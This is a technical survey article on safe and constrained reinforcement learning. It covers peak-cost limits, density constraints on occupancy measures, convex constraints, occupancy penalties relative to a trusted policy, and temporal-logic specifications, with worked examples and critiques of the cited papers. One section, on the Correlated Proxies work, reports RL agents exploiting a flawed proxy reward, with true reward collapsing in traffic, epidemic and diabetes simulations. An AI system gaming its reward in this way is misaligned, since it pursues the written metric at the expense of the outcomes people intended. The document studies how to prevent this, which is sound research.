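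This is safe but may be much stricter than necessary. On the original floor, the short route crosses three wet squares. If the robot takes it with probability p, its chance of getting wet is p, but the expected number of wet steps is 3p. With δ at 10%, the robot may take the short route on only one trip in 30, although one in ten would meet the requirement. If the state also records whether the robot has already been wet, the designer can assign a cost to only the first wet square, and the expected cost equals the probability of getting wet.

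A designer can also limit the cost of each step. An episode budget is a special case of this, because Wachi and colleagues show that a run stays within its budget exactly when the cost of each step is no higher than the budget remaining. Each step's limit then depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated, so the designer could not set the limits before the run. Wachi and colleagues consider single-step limits easier to handle than limits on totals, and the methods that guarantee safety during training mostly use single-step limits.

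The algorithm still has to look ahead. A robot moving at full speed ten centimetres from the puddle is dry and has a cost of 0, but it can no longer stop in time. The robot must avoid such states as well as the wet ones, so the algorithm has to work out which states leave it able to stay safe. According to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly et al., 2026), the certificates that engineers use for this are often too conservative or require known dynamics, while a more rigorous analysis takes a lot of computation.

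### When a peak limit becomes an average again

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues want to prevent single large violations, so they limit the peak cost of a run. Because the literal version is difficult to evaluate and can be pessimistic, they replace it with an expected peak, which they compute step by step:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,c(s) + \gamma \max\{c(s),\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\}$$

Here V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose, and its value at the start of an episode must not exceed b. In a deterministic setting, they consider this equivalent to the literal limit. When the policy or the environment is random, the limit applies to an average over runs.

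Their own two-state example makes the difference clear. At each step, the agent can stop, for a final reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on the peak is 0.4. The best policy depends heavily on how the designer interprets the limit:

| Limit of 0.4 on | Best policy | Return | Runs with a peak above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
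| Nothing | Always continue | 80 | 100% |
| Expected peak, policy with memory | Toss a coin once: continue for ever (80%) or stop | 64.8 | 80% |
| Expected peak, policy without memory | Toss a new coin at every step: continue (80%) or stop | 25.7 | 80% |
| Peak of every run | Stop at once | 4 | 0% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the example to prove that these problems can have a duality gap. The Lagrangian method puts the best return at 64.8, but the best policy without memory earns only 25.7. In this example, the gap disappears if the agent may toss a coin once and remember the result. In an ordinary CMDP the memory would be unnecessary, because a policy without it can reproduce the same occupancy and therefore the same return and cost value, but such a policy cannot reproduce the same expected peak. The last column matters more to a designer who wants to rule out large violations, because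 both policies that satisfy the limit on the expected peak exceed that limit in four runs out of five.

Because of the gap, they abandon the multiplier and choose a fixed number β. At each update, the algorithm divides the loss in reward by β, compares the result with the amount by which the peak exceeds its limit, and reduces whichever is larger. They prove that the excess is at most ε if β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε) and rewards are suitably scaled. They used a β of 25 in one environment and 30,000 in another. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a β of 25 guarantees only that the peak exceeds its limit by at most 4.

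The environment with a β of 25 was CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. An episode lasts up to 500 steps but ends early if the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts by more than 12°. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote two cost functions for it. The first is 0 while the cart is within 1 unit of the centre and equals its distance from the centre beyond that. It also adds 10 if the episode ends before step 450, so the agent can't keep its cost low by dropping the pole. The limit on this function's peak is 2. The second also covers tilts of more than 8°, and its costs rise as the cart or pole gets closer to the point where the episode ends. Its limit is 0.5.

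The agents learned to stay below both limits, but the first limit is too loose to keep the cart in the safe region. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe this region as 1 unit on either side of the centre, yet a limit of 2 allows the cart to move almost 2 units away. Any limit below 1 would have enforced the safe region, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at its edge. The agent trained with random changes in gravity stayed inside the region anyway in a later test, with a peak cost of zero.

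The other environment, a simulated running robot, had a cost that was easier to interpret. The cost was the amount by which the robot's largest joint torque exceeded 0.5. The limit on this cost was 0.1, so the torque could not exceed 0.6. An engineer could take such a number from a motor's data sheet. But a peak limit does not restrict how often the robot approaches that torque, so wear from repeated strain would need a separate limit.

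### Caution during training

Wachi and colleagues note that limits that must hold with probability 1 usually make agents safer but lower their reward. Whether to use such a limit depends on how serious a violation would be. When the limit has to hold also matters, because many algorithms aim to satisfy it only at the end of training, which may be too late for a robot that learns in the real world.

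*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy used during training to meet the limit on expected cost. Earlier methods of this kind tighten the constraints to allow for uncertainty about the environment, and the paper argues that they tighten them too much. Its algorithm draws several plausible models of the environment and looks for a policy that meets the limit in all of them. As the agent collects data, the models become more alike and the agent can try policies that earn more reward.

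The guarantee holds with high probability, but the designer must supply an initial model with a known bound on its error. At least one policy must also meet the limit with some margin in every environment that the bound allows. If the warehouse robot's designer can't say how slippery the floor might be, the robot has no safe policy to start from. The limit applies to each policy's expected cost, so a single training run may still exceed it.

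## How do constraints on occupancy measures work, and what do they spare the designer?

A rate limits how often one named event may happen. In 2021, Qin and colleagues proposed setting such limits for every state at once, which they call density constrained reinforcement learning. The density ρ(s) is the discounted time that a policy spends in state s, and the designer sets a minimum and a maximum for it:

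$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_{\min}(s) \le \rho^\pi(s) \le \rho_{\max}(s) \;\text{ for every state } s .$$

A maximum occupancy can keep vehicles from crowding a charging station. A maximum of zero bans a state. A minimum can make delivery vans visit every depot often enough. The designer can leave any other state unrestricted by giving it a minimum of zero and a maximum equal to the total occupancy.

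### From bounds to a modified reward

The method gives each state two multipliers, σ₊(s) for the maximum and σ₋(s) for the minimum. With finitely many states, the Lagrangian is

$$
\begin{aligned}
& J_R(\pi) + \sum_s \sigma_-(s)\big(\rho^\pi(s) - \rho_{\min}(s)\big) - \sum_s \sigma_+(s)\big(\rho^\pi(s) - \rho_{\max}(s)\big) \\
&= \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,\big[r(s,a) + \sigma_-(s) - \sigma_+(s)\big] + \text{constant} .
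\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows because return and density are both sums over the occupancy measure. The constant contains only bounds and multipliers, so the policy doesn't affect it. For fixed multipliers, this is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r + σ₋ − σ₊. The multipliers lower the reward in states the agent visits too often and raise it in states it visits too rarely.

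Qin and colleagues describe this as a duality between densities and Q-functions. A Q-function gives the expected return after a given action in a given state. The density of a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states. In their proof, the Q-function is the multiplier for this balance equation.

No feasible policy has a higher return than one that meets three conditions: every density lies within its bounds, each multiplier is positive only where the density is exactly at the corresponding bound, and the policy maximises the modified reward. Any feasible alternative does at least as well on the multiplier terms, because it can't exceed a maximum or fall below a minimum. Its total modified reward is no higher, so its actual return can't be higher either.

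The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and with all multipliers at zero, and record some episodes.
2. Replace each recorded reward r with r + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s).
3. Improve the policy on these records with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Record new episodes with the new policy and estimate the density of each state.
5. Change σ₊(s) by α(ρ(s) − ρ_max(s)) and σ₋(s) by α(ρ_min(s) − ρ(s)), where α is a step size, and set any negative result to zero.
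6. Go back to step 2 unless the policy meets the conditions for a solution.

With finitely many states, step 4 only requires counting. For each visit at time j, the algorithm adds γ^j/N to the state's density, where N is the number of episodes. If γ is 0.99 and one vehicle out of 100 is at a station at times 3 and 7, the algorithm adds (0.970 + 0.932)/100, or about 0.019, to that station's density.

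In a continuous space, the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits to each state doesn't work. Qin and colleagues instead use a kernel, which spreads each visit over nearby states. Suppose ten one-step episodes with an electric motor end at 61, 63, 66, 69, 71, 73, 74, 76, 77 and 84 °C, and the density at 80 °C may be at most 0.02 per degree. A flat kernel 2 degrees wide covers 79 to 81 °C, where there are no readings, so the estimated density is 0. A kernel 10 degrees wide covers 75 to 85 °C, where there are three, so the estimate is 3/(10 × 10) = 0.03. Whether the data satisfy the bound therefore depends on the kernel width.

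The algorithm can't store a multiplier for each of infinitely many states, so it stores multipliers for a sample of states and interpolates linearly between them. Suppose a motor is too often at 90 °C and the nearest other sampled temperature is 70 °C, where there is no penalty. The agent will then also receive half the 90 °C penalty at 80 °C, even if the density there is not too high.

### Two charging stations

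For example, a vehicle might choose between two charging stations once per episode. Station A gives a reward of 1.0 because it is closer, station B gives 0.8, and A may receive at most 60% of visits. Episodes last one step, so the density of a station is its share of visits. The best feasible policy chooses A in 60% of episodes and B in 40%, for an average reward of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

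At first, every vehicle goes to A, which exceeds the bound by 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, σ₊ for A rises by 0.04 per round and reaches 0.20 after five rounds. Both stations are then worth 0.80. The next five rounds go as follows if the agent resolves the tie in favour of A:

| Round | σ₊ for A | Modified reward of A | Choice | New σ₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | A | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.76 | B | 0.18 |
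| 8 | 0.18 | 0.82 | A | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.78 | B | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.84 | A | 0.20 |

The cycle then repeats. The agent chooses A in three rounds out of five, so the average over the cycle is 60% and the average reward is 0.92. But no single round produces the right policy, for the same reason that the monitoring agent's best multipliers did not determine its behaviour. The stopping test in step 6 also never succeeds, because the agent breaks the bound whenever it chooses A, and when it chooses B, station A is below its bound but still has a positive multiplier.

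An operator could save the five policies and draw one at random for each vehicle, which would send about 60% of the fleet to A every day. Drawing one policy a day for the whole fleet would instead send every vehicle to A on about 60% of days.

Qin and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends up near the best multipliers even if each policy update is somewhat imperfect. The proof assumes that the objective, written as a loss to minimise, is strongly convex, meaning that it curves enough for each set of multipliers to have only one best density. An ordinary return is linear in the density and doesn't satisfy this assumption, so Qin and colleagues suggest adding a curved term.

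In the example, the designer could subtract μ/2 times the sum of the squared shares of the two stations. With μ at 0.1, the multiplier settles at 0.18 and the agent sends exactly 60% of vehicles to A. With μ at 2, the term distorts the solution, and the agent sends only 55% to A and earns 0.91. The designer therefore has to choose μ as well. The extra term also can't be written as a fixed reward, because the penalty for visiting a station depends on how often the agent goes there.

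Many reinforcement learning algorithms already reward randomness with an entropy bonus. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, this makes the objective strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so there is only one best occupancy. But the bonus also changes the problem, and its size is another setting the designer must choose.

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared violation to the multiplier term, which breaks the tie without moving the solution. At a multiplier of 0.20, the 60/40 policy then scores higher than any other. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this method to make the final policy, and not just an average of policies, converge to the solution.

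### What the experiments tested

Qin and colleagues compared their method with three algorithms that limit cost values. CPO enforces the constraint inside each policy update, PCPO first updates the policy for reward and then projects it back onto the feasible set, and RCPO subtracts the cost, scaled by a multiplier, from the reward. They used networks of the same size for all four methods and wrote their own version of RCPO because no official code was available. They averaged the main results over ten trials and reported them only as plots, so the size of most differences is hard to judge.

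Their main task was the Manhattan vehicle problem, with 1,024 road junctions and 137 charging stations. A vehicle starts at a random junction, picks a direction at each junction and, at a station, chooses how long to charge. It loses reward in proportion to the distance it drives and gains 10 at the goal. Charging longer helps a vehicle keep enough energy but fills the stations. In the plots, the density method stayed within the limit at the 16 busiest stations, while the other three exceeded it. All four methods kept enough energy, and the density method earned the most reward.

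This comparison depends on how the other methods received the limits. Qin and colleagues converted the density limits into thresholds on cost values, but they don't state whether each station had its own cost. If each had its own indicator cost, the requirement would be exactly the same for every method, but if all stations shared a single cost, the result would mainly confirm that one total is too coarse.

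The experiment also doesn't simulate vehicles that meet each other. A single vehicle drives 2,000 episodes, which Qin and colleagues treat as equivalent to 2,000 vehicles. The density adds up visits over the whole episode, so apart from the effect of discounting, it can't distinguish 100 visits spread over a day from 100 vehicles arriving at once, a difference that matters to an operator with ten charging points. To limit crowding at each moment, the designer would have to include the time in the state and set a bound for every station and period.

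The other tasks test different parts of the claim:

- In motor control, the agent has to follow a changing target speed without letting the motor get hot too often. The density method followed the target most closely while respecting the limit. When the motor was hot, it reduced the power, whereas RCPO only stopped increasing it.
- In crop spraying, a drone releases pesticide at a constant rate over five areas with different minimum and maximum doses, and it controls the dose through its speed and position. The density method treated the largest share of the land correctly and finished fastest. In two other configurations, RCPO matched it on the dose but took longer.
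- In three tasks with the physics simulator MuJoCo and two from Safety Gym, the original limits on cost values became density limits. The density method generally earned more reward within the thresholds. With a simulated four-legged robot, it was behind PCPO for the first 400 policy updates and then overtook it.
- In a simple rover task with a limit on the time spent in one dangerous area, the density method and RCPO used similar amounts of energy and both met the limit.

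In the crop-spraying task, the drone also earned 1 whenever the dose in the area below it entered the required range and lost 1 whenever the dose left that range, so the designers had written part of the requirement into the reward by hand. In the MuJoCo and Safety Gym tasks, the requirement was the same before and after the conversion, so any advantage there must come from the training algorithm and can't be evidence that densities are easier to specify.

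The only table of numerical results is in the appendix. It compares Qin and colleagues' rule for updating multipliers with a random search, on a task where delivery vans drive to a central depot and the expected number of visits to each service point must meet a set minimum. The random search trains a policy for each of many sets of multipliers, then samples new sets near the best ones. Each run had a limit of 600 seconds.

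| Service points | Minimum density | Time, density method | Time, random search | Distance, density method | Distance, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.35 s | 163.69 s | 2.91 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.05 s | 183.81 s | 2.66 | 5.36 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.31 s | 466.32 s | 4.28 | 5.12 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 3.41 s | 227.15 s | 5.58 | 5.80 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 3.99 s | 527.26 s | 6.16 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5.28 s | Over 600 s | 6.27 | None |
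| 100 | 0.1 | 3.53 s | 161.62 s | 10.23 | 10.26 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 116.24 s | Over 600 s | 12.13 | None |
| 100 | 0.5 | 153.86 s | Over 600 s | 14.06 | None |

The density method found a feasible policy every time, and where both methods succeeded, its routes were shorter in five of six cases. This is good evidence that adjusting each multiplier based on its own violation works much better than guessing. However, both methods used the same density limits, so the table doesn't compare densities with cost functions.

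With 10 service points and a minimum density of 0.1, the average distance of 2.91 also looks too high, because it was only 2.66 with a minimum density of 0.3. Any policy that keeps the density at 0.3 or more also meets the 0.1 limit, so if the road network was the same, the best average distance for 0.1 was at most 2.66. In that case, 2.91 was at least 9% longer than the best.

### Is cost tuning "completely avoided"?

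In a finite state space, density constraints and cost thresholds can express the same requirements, provided the designer may use as many costs as there are states. This qualifies the statement by Qin and colleagues that density constraints "completely avoided" the design and tuning of cost functions. A maximum on the density of one state is the same as a threshold on an indicator cost for that state. A minimum is a threshold on the indicator cost of being anywhere else, because total occupancy is fixed. Conversely, Qin and colleagues show that a limit on any cost value is a limit on a weighted sum of densities.

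Qin and colleagues object that there may be far too many states to give each one its own indicator cost. This objection is fair when an algorithm trains a separate critic for each cost. A single table of visit counts can check every bound, but a value-based method could also use those counts for its indicator costs, and the density method needs multipliers for every state too. The density method's advantage is therefore in computation.

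Constraints on occupancy measures spare the designer from deciding how much worse one state is than another. In the Manhattan problem, the operator can set each station's limit from its capacity, without squaring vehicle numbers or weighing a crowded station against a longer trip. This is most useful when the requirement is a separate limit for each place.

A density limit is less useful when the requirement concerns a total. A limit of 0.02 per degree at every temperature from 80 to 100 °C would allow the motor to spend up to 40% of its time in that range, because 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. An engineer who wants at most 2% of the time above 80 °C needs one limit on the whole range, which is an ordinary indicator cost with a threshold. Setting separate limits, such as 10% of the time at 80–90 °C and 1% at 90–100 °C, requires the engineer to judge how quickly heat damages the motor, as a graded cost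 would.

The designer must still choose the step size and, in continuous spaces, the kernel, its width and the sample states for the multipliers. A density limit also depends on the discount factor, like any other limit on discounted time. On their project page, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the density to zero in states where a vehicle has too little power. The multiplier could then only rise, as with a threshold of zero on an indicator cost.

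According to the abstract, the method also guarantees that the constraints are satisfied. The conclusion excludes training from this guarantee and notes that the policies occasionally violated the limits in the first rounds.

### Convex constraints on behaviour

Some requirements are hard to express as separate limits on states because they concern the whole pattern of visits, such as that a robot explore a building evenly or behave much like an experienced driver. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) lets the designer express such requirements as a list of measurements and a convex set of acceptable values. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) The agent must find a policy whose expected discounted measurements lie in the set.

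The algorithm treats this as a game between two players. One player looks for the direction in which the measurements are furthest outside the set, and the other trains an agent with a reward for moving the opposite way. Suppose the shares of visits to stations A and B must be within a distance of 0.12 of an even split. If every vehicle goes to A, the shares are (1, 0), which is too far towards A, so the agent loses 0.71 for choosing A and gains 0.71 for choosing B. Over many rounds, the average of the measurements moves into the set. The result is again a mixture of policies, and the agent draws one of them at the start of each episode.

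The theorem bounds the remaining distance from the set after T rounds. If the measurements have length at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the bound is 100/√T, plus terms for imperfect training. Guaranteeing a distance of 1, when the measurements can add up to 100, would take 10,000 rounds, each with its own training run. This bound holds for cone-shaped sets and is looser for others.

In practice the algorithm was much faster. In 2019, Miryoosefi and colleagues tested it 25 times on a small grid where a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2 and the reward at least −0.17. Both their algorithm and RCPO met the safety limit with similar rewards after about 8,000 steps. A second version of their algorithm also had to keep the rover's visits within a distance of 0.12 of an even spread over half of the grid. RCPO cannot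 enforce this constraint. The rover visited more of that area under the second version.

The designer still had to choose thresholds, and based them on earlier runs. Miryoosefi and colleagues set the minimum reward slightly below what RCPO had achieved, and chose a maximum distance of 0.12 because the agent did not stay within it unless constrained to. A distance is also harder to interpret than a rate. With the two stations, a distance of 0.12 lets station A receive between 41.5% and 58.5% of visits. With 30 cells, an agent could never visit 9 of them, divide its time equally among the other 21, and still be within 0.12 of an even spread.

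Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, put the constraints directly on the occupancy measure d. They give four kinds of example:

| Requirement | Condition on the occupancy measure | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a cost value | Weighted sum of occupancies at most b | Cost function, threshold |
| Imitation | Distance from an expert's occupancy at most ε | Expert data, type of distance, ε |
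| Exploration | Entropy of the occupancy measure at least ε | ε |
| Robustness to a wrong cost | Underestimate of the cost value at most ε for every plausible cost | Set of plausible costs, ε |

Entropy, −Σ d log d, measures how evenly the agent divides its time. The condition as printed lacks the minus sign and would not define a convex set. The unit is also unfamiliar. An even split between two stations has an entropy of 0.693, a 60/40 split 0.673 and a 70/30 split 0.611. An operator who wants the agent to spend no more than 60% of its time at one station would have to convert that limit into a minimum entropy of 0.673, so the original density limit is better for this purpose.

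The robustness condition deals with mis-specification. If the designer knows only that the damage from a wet square is between 1 and 3, the condition can limit the worst-case extra cost.

Grontas and colleagues assume a finite environment with known transition probabilities. Their algorithm alternates between solving an ordinary decision problem with a quadratic term and projecting onto the constraint set. It converges to a single occupancy measure. Dividing each action's occupancy by the total for its state then gives the policy. For the two stations, an occupancy of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B gives the 60/40 policy without any switching.

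The algorithm of Grontas and colleagues can also help a designer whose limits are impossible to meet. If station A may receive at most 30% of visits and B at most 50%, the other 20% must exceed the limits. The algorithm finds the smallest change that makes the limits feasible, here raising both by 10 percentage points, and returns a policy for the relaxed limits instead of raising multipliers indefinitely.

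Grontas and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles. The agent could reach its destination when the allowed collision probability was 0.001 or 0.0002, but not when it was 0.00002. At the strictest limit, it avoided the obstacles but headed for the destination only if it was nearby. When they also required a shorter path, the agent appeared to choose at random between an unsafe route and wandering in an area without obstacles. A designer would learn that the two limits conflict, but would still have to decide which to relax.

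### When the environment is unknown

An agent that has to learn its environment can't project an occupancy measure onto a set, because it doesn't know which occupancies are achievable. *Double Duality* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the curved functions with a series of linear ones, so that each round is an ordinary problem with a reward. Suppose an agent has to raise the entropy of its visits but goes to station A 90% of the time and station B 10%. The slope of the entropy then gives B a bonus over A of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, times the constraint's multiplier. The bonus shrinks as the visits become more even.

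Both the excess loss and the violation, added up over T episodes, provably grow at most in proportion to √T. Halving the bound on the average violation therefore takes four times as many episodes. This result applies to a random mixture of all the policies from training. It assumes that some policy meets the constraints with room to spare, and that the algorithm can always find the best policy for the most favourable environment consistent with the data, which may itself be a hard planning problem.

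A more recent result, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), also holds only for a mixture of policies and covers a fixed objective without separate constraints. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) describe deep reinforcement learning methods for curved objectives with constraints as largely unexplored. They argue that algorithms such as PPO should handle these objectives, because they improve the policy in small steps and need only the local slope as a reward. Q-learning does not work without changes.

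Their demonstration used only a 5 × 5 grid. They looked for two policies that differ as much as possible but whose combined behaviour stays close to that of an initial policy. They measured closeness by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which quantifies how different two distributions are, and limited it to 0.1 bits. Their method found a nearly optimal pair. The designer doesn't have to write a cost for each square, but few operators could say whether 0.1 bits is the right limit for their robot.

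### Staying close to a trusted policy

All these methods enforce the written requirement, so they don't protect against a harm that the designer forgot. Occupancy measures can help with this if there is already a policy that people trust. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan train an agent on a flawed reward but subtract a penalty for visiting states and actions that the trusted policy rarely visits:

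$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1 .$$

Here μ is the occupancy measure normalized to sum to 1, and J is the return on the same scale. Suppose a trusted vehicle uses station A 10% of the time and station B 90%. A new policy that uses A 30% of the time has a χ² of 0.44, and one that always uses A has a χ² of 9. If the trusted vehicle never used A, any visit to A by the new policy would make χ² infinite.

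The method rests on a theorem about proxies that have a correlation r with the true reward in the situations the trusted policy encounters. If the new policy improves the proxy return by some number of standard deviations, the true return improves by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy improvement of 0.5 and a χ² of 0.25, the true return must improve by at least 0.25. With a χ² of 1, the bound is negative and the true return may fall. The theorem also applies to costs, with the written cost as a negative proxy reward and the true cost as a negative true reward. It then limits how far the true cost can rise above that of the trusted policy.

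The more common approach compares only the actions the two policies would take in the same state. But small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step led to blood-sugar levels far outside the healthy range. The paper tested both approaches on rewards from Pan and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

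| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions (χ²) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on states and actions visited (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty prevented the collapse in all three cases and beat the trusted policy, but in the epidemic simulation it still missed most of the possible improvement. A version that compared only the states visited did better in that simulation (−10.68), but in the traffic simulation it was worse than the penalty on actions (−2.18).

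*Correlated Proxies* criticises constrained reinforcement learning because it "simply shifts the difficulty" to specifying constraints and weights, but the occupancy penalty has a similar problem. The theorem suggests a λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r measures the proxy's agreement with the true reward. The designer can't calculate r without knowing the true reward, and choosing the best weight after the experiment, as in the table, requires the true reward too. The follow-up *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition, so its r also depends on a true reward that hasn't been specified.

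The penalty also limits the agent to what the trusted policy does at least occasionally. If the trusted warehouse robot always steers around the box of glassware, the new robot will too, even though no cost function covers glass. But if the trusted robot has never used a certain aisle, the new one can't use it either, even if it is safe and short.

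## How can a temporal-logic formula take the place of a cost function?

An occupancy measure shows how much time a policy spends in each state, but not the order in which it visits them. Many requirements depend on order, such as "fetch the parcel, then deliver it". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements, and engineers commonly use it to specify how computer systems must behave. In reinforcement learning, a designer can write an LTL formula instead of a cost function, and software converts the formula into a reward or a constraint.

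### The operators

A formula refers to named events, such as a for "the robot is at A". The labelling function determines which of these events hold in each state. The designer combines events with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four main operators for time:

| Formula | Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at the next step |
| F p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later step |
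| G p | always p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

For example, a patrol robot may have to stay out of a hazard h and keep visiting two places, A and B:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg h \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,a \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,b$$

The formula GF a means "always eventually a", which requires the robot to visit A again no matter how long it has been running. The formula is either true or false for an entire infinite run, so it needs no weights. The agent's task is to maximize the probability that it is true.

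### Keeping track of the last visit

Suppose A and B are at opposite ends of a corridor with a single square, M, between them, and the hazard is beside M. The robot should alternate between A and B, so its correct move at M depends on which it visited last. A cost function of the current state and action can't express this, because a move from M towards A has the same cost wherever the robot has been. If each visit to A or B earns a reward of 1, a robot that keeps returning to A scores as well as one that alternates.

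Minimum densities for A and B would distinguish these two robots, but they apply to an average over runs, so a robot could meet them by visiting only A in half of its runs and only B in the other half. A robot that tosses a coin at M keeps visiting both places forever, but it needs 8 steps on average to visit A and then B, while a robot that alternates needs 4.

A small automaton, a machine that changes state as events occur, can record the missing information. The table gives the automaton's next state for each place the robot may enter.

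| Automaton state | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters M | Robot enters the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: go to A next | 2 | 1 | 1 | Trap |
| 2: go to B next | 2 | 3 | 2 | Trap |
| 3: round complete, go to A next | 2 | 1 | 1 | Trap |
| Trap: formula violated | Trap | Trap | Trap | Trap |

A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters state 3 infinitely often. State 3 is therefore the accepting state, and each entry into it counts as an acceptance.

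The algorithm then combines the robot's square and the automaton's state into a single state. The resulting decision process is called the product. In it, (M, 1) and (M, 2) are different states, so the policy can send the robot to A from one and to B from the other. The robot still moves according to the environment's probabilities, and the automaton's state changes according to its table. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train on the product because the combined state contains all the information about the past that the policy needs.

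The product can be much larger than the original environment. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues used a program to translate formulas into automata. On a grid of 20 squares, a 4-state automaton produced 80 combined states, and a 47-state one produced 940.

Some formulas also require the agent to commit to one way of satisfying them. For example, FG a ∨ FG b means that the robot must eventually settle at A for good or at B for good. When the robot arrives at A, the automaton can't determine from the robot's path so far whether it will stay. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that commits the automaton to one of the two options. The agent can't undo a wrong choice during that episode, but it can choose differently in the next one.

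An agent can train on a formula in three main ways. It can earn a reward for each acceptance, receive a graded score for how clearly a trajectory satisfies the formula, or maximise an ordinary reward with the formula as a constraint.

The automaton can also help block forbidden actions, a technique known as shielding. Before each step, a program removes any action that could lead to the trap state from the agent's options. In the corridor, it would remove the move from M into the hazard. This can protect the robot even during training, but the program needs advance information about where each action may lead. Blocking the hazard alone doesn't make the robot visit A or B.

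### The discounting trap

The simplest reward is 1 for each acceptance, with the usual discount at every step. This can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a reliable policy always satisfies the formula and accepts at step 0 and every 100 steps after that. A risky policy accepts at every step in half of its runs, and in the other half enters the hazard immediately and never accepts. With a discount factor of 0.99, their returns are

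$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{reliable:}\quad & 1 + 0.99^{100} + 0.99^{200} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^{100}} \approx 1.6, \\
\text{risky:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent would choose the risky policy, even though that policy violates the formula half the time. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help. At 0.9999, the risky policy's return is about 5,000 and the other's is about 100, an even larger ratio. The problem is that the agent earns more reward by accepting more often, while the formula requires only that it keep accepting forever.

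The solution is to discount only at accepting steps. Each acceptance earns 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B, while the steps in between have no effect. If acceptances continue forever, the return is

$$(1-\gamma_B)\left(1 + \gamma_B + \gamma_B^2 + \dots\right) = 1,$$

however far apart they are. A run that never accepts earns 0. The reliable policy therefore has an expected return of 1 and the risky one 0.5, which are their probabilities of satisfying the formula.

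A run that accepts n times before it fails gets a return of 1 − γ_B^n, so γ_B has to be close to 1. If γ_B is 0.99, a robot that completes 100 rounds and then enters the hazard still gets 0.63.

Bozkurt and colleagues also keep a very weak discount γ at the other steps, because without it a learning algorithm may not find the correct values. In a loop with no accepting state, each state's value would only have to equal the next one's, so any number shared by all the states would be consistent. If Q-learning started with a value of 1 for every state in the loop, it would never correct those values.

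The weak discount can bring the trap back. The table shows the expected returns with a γ_B of 0.99.

| Discount γ at non-accepting steps | Reliable policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99999 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula if both discount factors approach 1 and 1 − γ becomes negligible compared with 1 − γ_B. In a finite environment, the policy with the highest return is therefore also the most likely to satisfy the formula if γ is high enough. The required γ depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Guarantees for learning from LTL are impossible in general.

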